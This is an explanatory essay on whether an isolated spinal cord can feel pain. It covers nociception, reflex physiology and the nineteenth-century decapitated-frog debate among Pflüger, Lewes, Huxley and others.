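# Can an isolated spinal cord feel pain? Simple nervous systems and the minimum for sentience

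## What is being asked, and how the spinal cord handles harm

The spinal cord is the column of nervous tissue that runs from the base of the brain down inside the backbone. It carries signals between the brain and body, and can also produce some movements without the brain. After a complete spinal injury that disconnects the legs from the brain, a person feels nothing in their legs and cannot move them at will. But when a doctor pricks the sole of one foot with a pin, the foot may pull away, and the person will not know it moved if they are looking elsewhere.

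*Spinal Cord Injuries*, a textbook by the neurologist Ludwig Guttmann, describes a 20-year-old soldier who was shot in June 1944. When he reached Stoke Mandeville Hospital in England eleven days later, his legs were limp and he had no sensation from just above the navel down. His reflexes, including leg withdrawal, returned over time. Physicians had known of such patients for a century. *The Doctrine of the Reflex-Function*, a nineteenth-century review, mentions "distinct and vigorous" leg movements after slight irritations that the patients did not feel at all.

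The patient does not feel the pinprick and can say so, but that testimony comes from the part of the nervous system above the injury. If the lower cord had some experience of its own, the patient could neither detect nor report it. Most people think the body contains no such hidden subject of experience. But if nothing feels the pinprick, what follows for animals whose whole nervous system seems to do no more than a severed cord does?

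Physiologists were already arguing about the first of these questions in the 1850s, when they experimented on decapitated frogs that wiped acid off their skin. The second now matters in practice as biologists look for pain in worms, insects and fish, because a severed cord also produces some of the behaviour they cite. Neural tissue grown in a dish and very simple machines raise the same difficulty.

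### Nociception, pain and sentience

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, whether or not anyone feels anything. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definitions most researchers use, defines it as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" (quoted in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*). Pain is an unpleasant experience that normally accompanies actual or threatened damage to the body.

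The IASP revised its definition of pain in 2020. The 1979 version covered experiences that go with tissue damage or that are "described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that this phrase implied that a being had to be able to talk. The new definition drops it and refers instead to experiences that resemble those associated with damage. Two of the attached notes bear on the spinal cord in opposite ways. According to one, a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain. According to the other, activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. During the revision, the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea objected that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell. The distinction matters for the spinal cord because people can agree on what pain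 in a severed cord would be and still have no agreed test for it.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. This good or bad quality is called valence. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, argues that a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences can fare well or badly, and so has interests. He takes having interests to be both necessary and sufficient for moral status. On this account, the capacity for pain alone would be enough to make something a moral patient.

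DeGrazia also considers creatures that are conscious but not sentient, whose experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Similarly, if the lower cord had a faint sensation of pressure with nothing bad about it, that would be an experience, which would be very surprising, but it would not be pain.

### Why a reflex shows only nociception

When a foot pulls away from a pin, the nervous system has detected something harmful and responded to it, which is called nociception. The movement alone gives no reason to conclude that anything hurt, because nociception and pain can each occur without the other. UCSF gives the examples of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery, and a patient who has pain after a stroke with no harmful stimulus causing it.

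Sometimes a single body provides the comparison. In 1838 William Elliott, a doctor in Carlisle, reported on a girl with a diseased spine and partial loss of feeling, and the journal digest *Physiology* relayed the case. When he pricked her left foot she said that it hurt, and the foot and leg moved. When he pricked the right foot, even hard enough to draw blood, that leg moved too and she felt nothing. (The movements were irregular jerks, and on the right at least they did not take the foot away from the pin, so this was not a textbook withdrawal reflex.)

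Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues measured the same thing in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023), using brief pulses of laser heat on the feet and lower legs of fifteen people with spinal injuries and twelve without. The uninjured people rated the pulses about 15 on average, on a scale where 100 was the worst pain imaginable, and their legs responded to fewer than one pulse in twenty. The injured people reported less pain, with average ratings below 5, but their legs responded far more often. Six of them had complete injuries, and none of the six reported any pain from the laser. The team chose heat that hardly moves a healthy leg, which exaggerates the contrast, and they did not report reflex rates separately for those six people.

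Veterinary examiners routinely distinguish spinal reflexes from conscious responses. In *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups*, Thomson, Field and colleagues (2025) squeezed the pups' flippers with forceps. They scored pulling the flipper back as a spinal reflex, and looked for behavior such as turning to look at the forceps as a sign of a conscious response. Turning the head is better evidence of a conscious response because the signal must first have travelled up past the lower cord.

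Many scientists go further than the IASP definition, which mentions no organ, and hold that pain needs a brain. UCSF's account includes this claim, and *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes pain as "an output of the brain". The claim may well be right, but it is empirical and needs separate evidence. It is also the point in dispute in the case of the severed cord.

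### From the skin to the muscle

The signal starts in a nociceptor, a sensory nerve cell whose endings respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. The cell's body sits in a small cluster of nerve cells beside the spine, with one fibre running out to the skin and another into the cord (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024, *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*).

Nociceptors have two main kinds of fibre. A-delta fibres have a thin coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up conduction, while C fibres have none. In an intact person, A-delta fibres carry fast pain and C fibres carry the slow, burning pain that follows. In the laser experiment, Franz and colleagues estimated speeds of 5 to 17 metres a second for the early responses, which fits A-delta fibres, and a little over 1 metre a second for the late ones, which fits C fibres. At those speeds, a signal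 takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel the metre or so from foot to cord along A-delta fibres, and most of a second along C fibres. The injured participants' reflexes fell into two corresponding clusters, one about a quarter of a second after the pulse and the other more than a second after.

Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the grey matter at the core of the cord. There they connect with interneurons, nerve cells that link other nerve cells. Some interneurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them, and the strength of the signal that leaves the dorsal horn depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

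From this point on, the wiring of the withdrawal reflex is short. According to the review *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion*, the path to the muscles that bend the leg has at least two excitatory interneurons, and therefore at least three synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). A parallel path, with one excitatory and one inhibitory interneuron, quiets the muscles that would straighten the leg. The knee jerk is simpler because it is a stretch reflex, and stretch reflexes have no interneuron between the sensory cell and the motor cell, according to the University of Oregon's *Chapter 10 Motor System*.

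The last nerve cell in the chain is a motor neuron. Its body lies in the ventral horn, at the front of the grey matter, and its fibre runs out to the muscle, where it releases acetylcholine, a chemical that makes the muscle contract and bend the leg. If the stimulus is strong, further interneurons carry the signal across the cord and the opposite leg straightens, which helps a standing animal keep its balance. *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury* gives a delay of about 50 to 70 milliseconds between a noxious stimulus to the skin and the response of the bending muscles in an uninjured person. The dorsal horn also feeds nerve cells that control heart rate and blood pressure, so a bodily stress response does not need the brain either.

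### The path to the brain

Other neurons in the dorsal horn send the signal up to the brain. Their fibres run in several bundles through the white matter, the outer ring of the cord, to the brainstem (the medulla, pons and midbrain, which join the cord to the rest of the brain) and to the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain, filters sensory signals and passes them on to the cortex. In older models, as van Strien and Hollmann summarise them, the somatosensory cortex registers what the stimulus is and where, the cingulate cortex how bad it feels, and the posterior insula how intense it is. Newer findings have made this division less clear. No region processes only pain, and people often still feel pain after substantial damage to these pathways.

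Regions of the midbrain and medulla also send fibres down to the dorsal horn, where they can weaken or strengthen the signal. Opioids and placebos relieve pain partly through this pathway. In an intact person, the brain therefore influences the withdrawal reflex, even though the cord carries it out.

### What a cut removes and what it leaves

A transection is a complete cut through the spinal cord. Physiologists call an animal with such a cut a spinal animal, because the cord alone controls the body below the cut. A decapitated frog is also a spinal animal. In rats, experimenters often cut the cord in the upper chest. This severs the ascending fibres, so no signal from the hind legs can reach the brain through the cord, and the descending fibres, so the brain can neither move the legs nor damp their reflexes. The whole withdrawal circuit for the hind legs, from nociceptor to muscle, lies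 below the cut and survives, as do the circuits in the lower back that generate the stepping rhythm. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, take the standard view that such rats perceive no pain from the hind legs, because the ascending fibres are cut. This is hard to dispute for anything a rat perceives with its brain.

The surviving circuits do not work normally at first. The brainstem ordinarily supplies the cord with serotonin and noradrenaline, which keep its neurons excitable, and *Inhibition and Facilitation of the Spinal Locomotor Central Pattern Generator* attributes the loss of reflexes after a complete injury to the sudden lack of these chemicals. Excitability later returns, often to excess. In *Spinal Cord Transection-Induced Allodynia in Rats*, the animals' hind legs at first showed no reflex even when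 a stiff filament was pressed on the skin with a force of 100 grams. Their responses returned to the level of intact animals by about the second week, then became excessive, peaking at around seven weeks. A missing reflex on the day after the cut is therefore very weak evidence about what the cord can do.

The reflexes that return also differ from the old ones. In people with complete paralysis, a slower response, coming more than a tenth of a second after the stimulus, replaces the quick one. Franz and colleagues saw the muscles that pull the foot up contract together with those that push it down, which is an ineffective way to move the foot away from harm. *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord* (1918) summarises a still cruder response, which the neurologists Henry Head and George Riddoch described and called a mass reflex. In some of their patients, a scratch on the sole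 drew up the leg, emptied the bladder and caused heavy sweating, and a scratch on the abdomen could do the same.

Clinicians call a human spinal cord injury "complete" when there is no movement or sensation below it, but *Targeting Sensory and Motor Integration for Recovery of Movement After CNS Injury* notes that most patients still have some fibres crossing the damage, even where no function remains. True transection is uncommon in people, and gunshots are one of the few causes. Surgically cutting a rat's spinal cord therefore isolates the part below the cut more fully than most human injuries do.

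Decerebration is a cut higher up, so the animal loses its upper brain but keeps all or part of the brainstem joined to the cord. Signals from an injured leg no longer reach the cortex, but they still reach whatever remains of the brainstem. If the pons is intact, that includes the parabrachial complex, which van Strien and Hollmann describe as a general alarm system for threats. Results from decerebrate animals therefore do not automatically apply to spinal animals.

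### How large a system the cord is

It is tempting to think of the cord as a cable with a few reflexes attached, and so as something much smaller than the nervous system of any animal. The approximate numbers of neurons are these:

| System | Neurons |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm (whole animal) | 302 |
| Fruit fly (brain) | about 140,000 |
| Honeybee (brain) | up to about 1 million |
| Human spinal cord | about 200 million |

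The two insect figures leave out the nerve cord in the body, but including it would not change the order of magnitude. The human figure is for the entire cord, while an injury isolates only the part below it. Even a tenth of the cord would hold some 20 million neurons, about twenty times as many as a bee's brain. Neuron counts do not measure feeling, so the table is not a ranking of minds. But someone who thinks a bee can suffer and a severed cord cannot needs a reason other than size. The cord also does more than carry signals. Grau and colleagues point out that its grey matter consists mostly of interneurons, which increases its capacity to combine signals.

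## The decapitated frog and the dispute over a conscious spinal cord, 1853 to 1911

In the 1830s the English physician Marshall Hall gave the spinal reflex a strictly mechanical explanation. Something touches the skin, a nerve carries the impression to the spinal cord, and the cord reflects it along another nerve to the muscles. Hall held that this happens without any sensation. He recognised three other kinds of muscular action: breathing, voluntary movement (which depends on the brain), and movement that arises from the irritability of muscle itself. Only the reflex belonged to what he called the "true spinal system".

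Clarac (2005), in *The History of Reflexes Part 1*, judges that Hall's findings were less new than he claimed. In the eighteenth century Robert Whytt had destroyed a frog's spinal cord with a fine needle and found that the animal went limp and no longer reacted, so physiologists already knew that these reactions depended on the cord. Hall drew a sharp line between the cord, which he thought handled reflexes, and the higher parts of the nervous system, where he placed all mental processes. Under this scheme, a headless frog that wiped acid off its leg had to be acting mechanically, because it had no brain.

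The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger disagreed. In an 1853 book, he described what such a frog does when it cannot wipe in its usual way.

### Pflüger's experiment

Physiology texts gave instructions for the experiment for the rest of the century. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Remove or destroy the frog's brain, hang the frog from a hook, and touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
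2. Note which foot the frog uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog in water and wait five minutes.
4. Cut off that foot and put acid on the thigh again.

The frog now typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against some nearby surface. (Pflüger apparently cut the whole head off. Later experimenters more often left the head on and destroyed the brain with a needle, which they called pithing.)

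George Henry Lewes gave a fuller account in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877). Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who also worked as a physiologist, had repeated the experiment many times. After losing its foot, the frog first bent the leg as before and moved the stump to and fro, but the acid stayed where it was and the frog became restless. Sometimes it then straightened that leg and brought the other one across to rub the spot. Sometimes it bent its body towards the leg and rubbed the spot against its flank. When it did neither, Lewes rubbed the irritated leg with the frog's other foot, some way from the acid, and the frog at once moved that foot to the acid.

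So the frog does not reliably switch to another foot, a fact that short summaries tend to leave out. Lewes took this variation as evidence of feeling. He argued that a machine would do the same thing every time, and he could not conceive of one that tried a new method when the old one failed. This argument is weak because the cord's excitability changes, so its output would vary even if it felt nothing, and a mechanism can move on to a second routine simply because the acid is still stimulating the skin after the first. The physiologist Schröder van der Kolk had made a related objection, that connections between groups of nerve cells could produce movements so well adapted that nobody could tell them from voluntary ones. The experiment does show that the cord has more than one way of removing an irritant and can switch to another when the first leaves the irritant in place.

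Pflüger supported his reading with an experiment on a sleeping three-year-old boy. When he tickled the boy's right nostril, the boy pushed him away with his right hand, and when he tickled the left nostril, the boy used his left hand. Pflüger then laid the boy's arms down and held the left one in place with a pillow. When he tickled the left nostril again, the boy tried to move the trapped arm, then drew his head aside, and finally rubbed the nostril with his right hand. Because an awake child does the same, Lewes concluded that the sleeping child must also have feeling and will, and that the headless frog must have them too. But someone who thinks that a sound sleeper feels nothing can conclude from the same comparison that changing hands requires no feeling.

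Pflüger concluded that the cord produces consciousness independently of the brain, in mammals as well as frogs. In a passage that Huxley quoted in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), Pflüger wrote that a kitten with a divided spinal cord "has two souls". He claimed that the front half cries, runs, bites and scratches, while the back half feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily.

### Lotze's reply and the raised leg

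The philosopher and psychologist Rudolph Lotze answered Pflüger almost at once. He suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while it still had a brain, and that the headless frog merely repeated them. Clarac reports that Lotze also noted how little a decapitated frog does. Its few activities are complex, but Lotze attributed them to a kind of persistent memory in connections that already existed.

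If he was right, a frog should fail when it meets a problem it has never faced before. T. H. Huxley, the English biologist best known for defending Darwin, described such a test. The experimenter cuts off the frog's head below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, so that only the cord is left, then draws one leg up at a right angle to the body and puts acid on it. The other leg slowly rises into a matching position until its foot can rub the acid off. Huxley observed that a frog would not normally meet this problem in its life.

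That rules out a stored copy of one particular movement. A looser version of Lotze's idea is still possible, because the frog may have learned a general way of bringing a foot to any irritated spot and applied it when it raised the leg. It may also have inherited that ability and needed no training. As further evidence against the training theory, Lewes cited the physiologist Freusberg, who had noticed that an animal's legs grow more skilful with practice after the cord is cut, so some of the skill must develop after the brain has lost contact with them. Lewes also cited infants born without brains, who sucked and cried although their cords had never been trained by a brain. But those infants also breathed, which by Lewes's own account depends on the medulla, so they are poor evidence about an isolated cord.

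These points all concern where the skill came from, so Lotze could have been entirely wrong about them and still right that the frog felt nothing.

### What survives each cut

Much of the early confusion came from the word "decapitated". In his first papers on the subject, Lewes used it without saying which parts of the brain he had destroyed, and a frog's abilities depend heavily on which parts are left. From front to back, a frog's brain consists of the cerebral hemispheres, the optic lobes (part of the midbrain), the cerebellum and the medulla, which continues into the spinal cord. The table combines the findings of Huxley and Lewes with those Klein collects from other physiologists.

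| What is left | What the frog still does | What it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Cord only | Pulls its legs away, wipes off acid, reaches a leg held in an odd position, changes feet | Breathe, turn over when laid on its back |
| Cord and medulla | Breathes, turns over, pushes pincers away, lifts a foreleg to an irritated eye | Hop or crawl away |
| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Sits upright; swims, walks and jumps if something touches it | Keep its balance in difficult positions |
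| Everything except the hemispheres | Balances on a turning hand, jumps round obstacles, swallows food put in its mouth | Feed itself, move without a stimulus |

Only the top row concerns an isolated cord. The important result there came from William Rutherford, who reported in 1871, in lectures printed in *The Lancet*, that a frog without a medulla still finds another way to wipe off acid after losing its preferred foot. Pflüger's central finding therefore holds for an isolated cord.

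The more spectacular feats are little evidence about an isolated spinal cord, because the animals were decerebrate and still had part of the brain. Many of these feats come from Friedrich Goltz, whom Klein considers perhaps the most skilful experimenter in the dispute. In 1869 Goltz described a frog that swam up towards the surface, met an inverted jar, went back down until it was clear of the rim, and then swam up outside. Klein presents this frog as having no brain, but by Huxley's account a frog with only its cord does not swim at all, so this one must have kept at least the hindmost part of its brain. In another of Goltz's experiments, the frog had lost only its hemispheres. When he put an obstacle between it and the light and irritated its hind parts, it jumped forward and passed the obstacle on one side or the other.

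In 1870 Huxley wrote that a frog without hemispheres can see. In 1874 he wrote that it sees nothing, although visible objects act through its brain on its movements. He seems to have had the same behaviour in mind both times and to have changed only his view of whether to call it seeing.

### The frog in slowly heated water

Goltz also ran the best-known experiment against Pflüger's view. He placed a brainless frog and an intact one in water, which he heated gradually. The intact frog became agitated and tried to escape, but the brainless frog sat still until the heat killed it. It is hard to see why a spinal cord that could feel a drop of acid would not also feel lethal heat.

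Lewes replied that the brainless frog had lost its sensitivity to temperature but kept its other kinds of sensitivity. The physiologist Michael Foster found this hard to follow, and pointed out in *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* (1873) that a brainless frog does pull its leg away when only its toes are in gradually heated water. Removing the brain therefore does not by itself abolish the response to slow heating. Heating the whole body does, possibly because the warmth reaches the spinal cord and stops it working before the skin sends a strong enough signal.

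Foster's observation weakens both Lewes's defence of feeling in the cord and the use of the experiment as evidence against it, because a cord disabled by heat cannot show whether a working cord feels anything. Another physiologist, Heinzmann, had already reported that he could heat even intact frogs to death without their trying to escape if he did it slowly enough, although this was more difficult. If he was right, sitting still in hot water does not prove that an animal lacks feeling. The heated frog is still good evidence that a cord does not protect the whole body as a brain does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the acid caused pain.

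### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes first made his main argument in a paper that the anatomist Richard Owen read for him at a scientific meeting in Leeds in 1858. He settled on spontaneous action and choice between actions as the outward signs that an animal feels and wills. He then claimed that experiments show that either intact animals are unconscious machines or, in words that Klein quotes, "decapitated animals manifest sensibility and will".

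The reasoning applies to any behavioural sign of feeling. If the sign is choosing a new means when the old one fails, then the headless frog feels, because it does this. An opponent who denies that this behaviour is a sign of feeling must also deny it for an intact frog. Since nobody can observe a frog's feelings directly, the opponent then has no reason left to think that the intact frog feels anything. Lewes expected people to find this conclusion intolerable.

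In one of his early experiments, Lewes left a frog's head on, cut its spinal cord about halfway down the back, and let it recover. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled away on its forelegs, dragging its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they made crawling movements while the forelegs lay still, but they were too weak to push the whole body forward. Most observers would say that the hind legs had lost all voluntary movement, since they did nothing while the frog crawled. Lewes replied that by this standard the forelegs had lost it too, since they did nothing while the hind legs moved. He concluded that "each segment has its own volitional centre".

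The first part of that argument is sound. A cut stops signals in both directions, so one half staying still while the other moves doesn't show which half can feel or will. But this only removes one argument against feeling or will in the hind legs, and gives no reason to think they have either. The two halves are alike only in this respect, since the front half also sees, feeds and moves about without anyone touching it.

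Lewes later relied less on spontaneity as a sign, partly because he thought the distinction between spontaneous and provoked movement was too blurred to be useful. People call a dog's tail-wagging spontaneous, for example, even when the sight of its master set it off. He also disputed the claim that brainless animals never move of their own accord. On the second day after he cut off a toad's head, the toad was as lively as a frog with a severed cord and an intact brain. Another frog with a severed cord and an intact brain sat in the same spot for days. Lewes remarked that if this frog had been brainless, people would have cited its stillness as proof of the brain's role.

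By 1877 Lewes thought his opponents were also arguing in a circle. They held that only the brain feels, because reflexes continue without it, and that reflexes involve no feeling, because they continue without a brain. He compared them to a man who insists that gold comes only from Mexico and Peru. When shown a nugget from California, the man admits that assayers cannot tell it from gold, but says it must be a different metal, "auruminium", because gold comes only from Mexico and Peru. The comparison is fair against anyone who defines feeling as something brains do. Its weakness is that sensation cannot be tested as gold can, which Lewes conceded.

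Lewes also had to account for paralysed patients, who say they feel nothing when their legs kick. He called this the one fact that had prevented general acceptance of his view. His favourite case was a patient of the surgeon John Hunter who, when asked whether he felt the prick that made his leg kick, answered, "No: but you see my leg does." Most people took this as a joke, but Lewes thought the leg literally felt the prick, or more exactly that the segment of cord serving it did. He argued that the injury had divided one nervous system into two, and that only the upper one could talk. He added that if an amputated arm pushed away the scalpel of the anatomist dissecting it, he did not see how anyone could deny that the arm felt.

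Lewes nevertheless denied, in effect, that the separated half of an animal feels pain or pleasure. He thought that pain, pleasure, hope and terror were special forms of sensibility, and that the back half of the animal has few or none of the organs they require. It lacks the special senses and the brain, which he called the chief combining centre. He also knew of patients who could no longer feel pain but still felt temperature, so he had some reason to treat pain as separable from sensation in general.

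Lewes, the most capable defender of the conscious cord writing in English, did not claim that the cord was sentient. His account implies that a spinal frog has sensations, but not that any of them are unpleasant. His reason for leaving out pain is rather weak. It is not clear why an animal would need eyes or ears to be hurt by acid on its skin, and a critic could fairly ask why wiping off the acid is enough to show sensation but not enough to show that the sensation is unpleasant.

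### Huxley's answers of 1870 and 1874

Huxley accepted the experiments but rejected the conclusion. In an 1870 address on the frog's soul to the Metaphysical Society, a London debating club, he imagined cutting a frog in two just in front of the medulla and sending the head and trunk a hundred miles each in opposite directions. Both parts would still act purposively. If the soul were in only one part, the other would be acting purposively without one, so purposive action would not require a soul. If the soul were in both, it would either stretch over two hundred miles or divide into parts, and Huxley could not see how it would then differ from matter.

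He thought that anyone who believed frogs had souls would have to agree with Pflüger. He set aside the separate question of whether the frog was conscious as "a totally insoluble problem". People constantly do purposive things without being aware of them, and the frog's simpler actions might all be unconscious too.

Four years later, Huxley was much more confident in his Belfast address, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874). He started from human injuries. A man with a divided spinal cord feels nothing when someone cuts or burns his feet, but his consciousness is otherwise intact. Pressure on the front part of the brain, or extensive injury to it, abolishes consciousness altogether. Huxley inferred that human consciousness very probably depends on the front of the brain and has nothing to do with the rest of the nervous system. He reasoned that the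 same is probably true of other vertebrates, so a frog's spinal cord is unlikely to be conscious.

Huxley conceded that if someone insists that the cord below the injury has its own consciousness, with no way of making itself known to the consciousness in the brain, "there is no means of driving him from his position ...". He added that the claim could not be proved either, and fell back on the legal maxim that what does not appear should be treated in the same way as what does not exist.

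The maxim is sensible advice about what to assert, but it is not evidence that the cord feels nothing. Yet a few pages later Huxley wrote that we have "most complete assurance" that the spinal frog is unconscious, "a mere insensible machine", and he had already said that experimenters could work on it "without remorse". Nothing he reported about frogs since 1870 explains the change. The human analogy doesn't explain it either, because he had already used it in 1870 to support the more modest claim that the cord had no connection with whatever consciousness the frog possessed.

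Huxley was far more cautious about whole animals. He thought nobody could positively refute Descartes, who had held that animals are unconscious machines. But he rejected that view because animals have a less developed form of the organ on which human consciousness depends, and because a mistake could have terrible consequences for them. He said it was better to "err on the right side". He did not extend this caution to the severed cord. One can defend the difference, since an intact frog has the front part of the brain and a severed cord does not, but the defence depends on the inference from human patients.

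Lewes attacked that inference in 1877. Destroying an animal's medulla stops its breathing, he argued, but no physiologist would call the medulla the organ of breathing, because breathing also requires lungs. In the same way, brain damage may stop consciousness even if consciousness is not located in the brain. He preferred to rely on what an animal can still do after an operation, since the operation may have removed an ability only by disturbing the rest of the system. He cited the French physiologist Paul Bert, who found that removing the right hemisphere of a chameleon's brain paralysed its left limbs, but that the limbs recovered when he removed the left hemisphere as well.

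This shows that Huxley was too quick to infer where consciousness is located from what damage abolishes, but it gives little support to the claim that the cord feels. Without the medulla, the lungs remain but stop working. If feeling depends on the brain as breathing depends on the medulla, then a cord without a brain does not feel. Lewes could reply that breathing does not always need a medulla, since many animals without one respire, and air also passes through the skin. But he would then have to show that the cord is like the skin and unlike the lungs. His only evidence is that the spinal frog behaves as if it felt, and Huxley did not accept behaviour as evidence of feeling.

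### Consciousness as a steam-whistle

Huxley escaped the dilemma by accepting part of the option that Lewes thought nobody would choose. He agreed that intact animals are conscious but denied that their consciousness has any effect. He compared it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. Huxley extended it to human beings, whom he called "conscious automata". On this view, the feeling of deciding to act is a symbol of the brain state that causes the action.

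Huxley argued that the frog walks, hops and swims just as well without consciousness as with it, so there is no reason to think consciousness contributes anything. The Spectator, in November 1874, called this a "broad, startling, and in our belief, false inference". The argument assumes that the operated frog is unconscious, which is exactly what Pflüger and Lewes denied. The operated frog also does less than an intact one. Huxley himself described a frog without hemispheres as starving rather than feeding itself and sitting still until something stimulates it. If losing the hemispheres removes consciousness, as he believed, then much of the frog's behaviour disappears with it. That does not prove that consciousness causes the behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that consciousness has no effect.

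Huxley also used a human case reported by the French physician Mesnet. A sergeant who had been shot through the skull in the Franco-Prussian War had episodes every few weeks that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. During them he walked, ate and smoked, once sang three songs to an imaginary audience, and drank vinegar without a grimace. Pins and strong electric shocks produced no sign of pain. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious during these episodes, but thought the frog made it reasonable to assume he was. However, Huxley's reason for thinking the frog unconscious had come from other injured people, so the frog added no independent evidence about consciousness.

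### Can several signs together separate the two frogs?

Lewes's dilemma is strongest when a single behaviour is taken as the sign of feeling. Spinal and intact frogs both wipe and both change feet, so neither behaviour distinguishes them. But people usually credit an intact frog with feeling because of many behaviours. It catches food, moves without a prod, turns itself over, swims, finds its way round obstacles, and tries to get out of water that is becoming too hot. A frog with only its spinal cord does almost none of this. Someone who takes all these behaviours together as evidence can think that the intact frog feels and doubt that the spinal frog does, without contradiction.

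Klein compares a mark of consciousness to a card in a library catalogue. The card is a good guide to whether the book is on the shelf, but sometimes the card is there and the book is not. If signs of feeling are fallible in the same way, they can add up, and an animal that shows many of them has a better claim to feeling than one that shows few. Klein does not use the comparison against Lewes.

Lewes had a partial answer. He asked his readers to imagine a man who loses his sight, then his hearing, taste and smell. The man's experience becomes poorer with each loss, but he still feels touch, heat and pain. Perhaps the cord also still feels, and lacks many of the signs on the longer list only because it has lost its eyes, mouth and organs of balance. A cord without eyes will not avoid obstacles whether or not it feels, so its failure to avoid them is weak evidence that it feels nothing. But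 explaining why signs are missing is not evidence that the cord feels, and the intact frog would still show many more of them.

The list also needs independent support, because collecting whatever the spinal frog cannot do and calling those things the signs of feeling repeats the problem with auruminium. The natural source of support is human beings. A good sign would be an ability that people have when they report feeling something and lack when they report feeling nothing. By that test, pulling a foot away is a poor sign, because paralysed patients do it and report nothing. Lewes would object that the reports come from above the injury. Using them to choose the signs already assumes that there is no hidden subject below, and Huxley had admitted that logic cannot rule one out.

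A collection of signs therefore answers the dilemma as Lewes stated it, because we do not have to call both frogs conscious or both unconscious. But the signs disappear gradually as the cut moves back through the brain, with no obvious point at which to say that feeling has ended. An intact animal that never showed many of the signs, such as a worm, may also look rather like the spinal frog.

### Levelling up or levelling down

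William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), named choice and the pursuit of ends as the marks of a mind, which is close to what Lewes had proposed in 1858. But James did not think the frog could settle the dispute, for reasons he had given in an 1879 article and repeated, lightly reworded, in the book.

James wrote that anyone arguing from the continuity between brain and cord "can either level up or level down". Levelling down starts from the premise that the cord acts intelligently without being conscious, and concludes that the brain's intelligence may be equally mechanical, even though the brain is conscious. Levelling up starts from the brain, where intelligence goes together with consciousness, and concludes that the cord must have some consciousness too because it acts in a similar way. Such arguments, he wrote, "can eat each other up to all eternity", and nothing in the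 experiments favours one starting point over the other.

He was right about arguments that rest on continuity alone. The arguments become less evenly matched once we count the differences between a spinal frog and an intact one as well as the similarities. But someone who levels up can always say those differences are only a matter of degree, as Lewes did.

The dispute nevertheless ended, and Klein's lecture is largely about how. He separates two questions that the physiologists tended to treat as one. The first was which abilities survive which cut, and they agreed on this fairly easily once they had experiments that others could repeat. The second was whether the cord is conscious. Klein argues that no experiment could settle this, because a researcher must first adopt some principle about what counts as a sign of consciousness. He finds the same idea in the philosopher David Chalmers,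 who calls such principles "pre-experimental".

According to Klein, the success of a research programme settled the matter in practice. Physiologists who looked for mechanical explanations kept finding them, and extended the reflex from a few spinal movements to the whole nervous system. James summed up their optimism by saying that if the cord is a machine with few reflexes, the hemispheres may be a machine with many. By the end of the century most physiologists sided with Pflüger's opponents. Ivan Pavlov and later B. F. Skinner carried the approach into psychology, and Skinner devoted his 1930 doctoral dissertation to extending the reflex to all behaviour.

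Klein's best evidence is a laboratory manual that the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon published in 1911. Cannon had his students repeat Pflüger's experiment and then told them that "purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements". His only argument was the suggestion that the frog was probably repeating movements it had made when intact. Lotze had given the same reply more than fifty years earlier, and Cannon did not mention the problem the raised leg posed for it.

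This account persuasively explains why physiologists stopped arguing, but it gives little reason to think that they had found out whether the cord feels. Explaining a movement without mentioning feeling does not show that feeling is absent, and the behaviourists explained the actions of healthy dogs and people in the same way. Klein goes further and treats epiphenomenalism and its rival as rules of method that are neither true nor false, and that scientists should judge by the research they support. That may be a reasonable view of how a laboratory chooses its assumptions, but it is much harder to accept for Pflüger's question. Either the acid feels like something to the spinal frog or it does not, whichever assumption physiologists found more productive.

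## Reflex physiology, decerebrate mammals and headless insects, 1904 to 1990

By the time Cannon wrote his manual, the English physiologist Charles Sherrington had shown how to study a severed spinal cord in detail without asking whether it felt anything. His Yale lectures, published as *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), treat the reflex as the unit from which the nervous system builds behaviour. Many of his examples come from spinal dogs, and later physiologists used these animals as the standard example of behaviour without feeling.

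### The scratch reflex

A few months after Sherrington cut a dog's spinal cord in the neck, he could very easily make the dog scratch. When he tickled the skin or lightly pulled a hair anywhere in a saddle-shaped area over the back and shoulders, the hind leg on that side scratched at about four strokes a second. A weak current through a fine pin among the hair roots had the same effect.

Sherrington concluded that the rhythm of scratching arises inside the spinal cord, somewhere between the incoming sensory fibres and the motor neurons. When he gave shocks at rates from about one to more than five hundred a second, the dog's leg kept nearly the same beat. Stronger shocks raised it only slightly, in one case from 4.5 strokes a second to 5.8. Tickling a second spot while the dog was already scratching did not disturb the beat. He ruled out the muscle and its motor neurons as the source of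 the rhythm because they responded differently in other reflexes.

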